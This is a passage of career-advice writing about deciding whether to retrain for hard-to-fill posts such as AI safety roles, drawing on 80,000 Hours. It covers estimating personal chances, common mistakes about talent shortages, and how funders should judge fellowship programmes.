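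An average acceptance rate is a poor guide to any one person's chances. A short research project or a few applications can give a better estimate before someone gives up a year's income. The estimate should cover all the suitable posts the training would open up, since few people retrain to apply for just one. Someone who expects to be a strong candidate for several hard-to-fill posts should probably try for them. If the only posts a person could realistically get would otherwise go to another excellent candidate, that person may do more good by donating or learning a rarer skill.

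### Common mistakes

The best-known mistake is to assume that anyone can help with a shortage. 80,000 Hours points out that an employer three times as keen to hire as usual might accept 3–30% of applicants instead of 1–10%, and would still reject most of them. Those rejected may be very capable but have different skills. 80,000 Hours also often sees people make the opposite mistake, ruling themselves out of jobs that would have suited them.

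People also base choices that will matter for ten years on today's shortages. By 2018, 80,000 Hours had already seen once hard-to-fill posts attract so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart. A vacancy is a good reason for qualified people to apply now, but not for others to begin a long course.

A third mistake is to ignore where recruits come from, since hiring from other safety groups doesn't make the field any bigger. Training programmes can also double-count their successes, because about one in five alumni of the main AI safety fellowships has attended at least one other. Before paying for the next cohort, a funder should ask what its members would do without the fellowship, who will supervise them afterwards and whose jobs they are likely to take.
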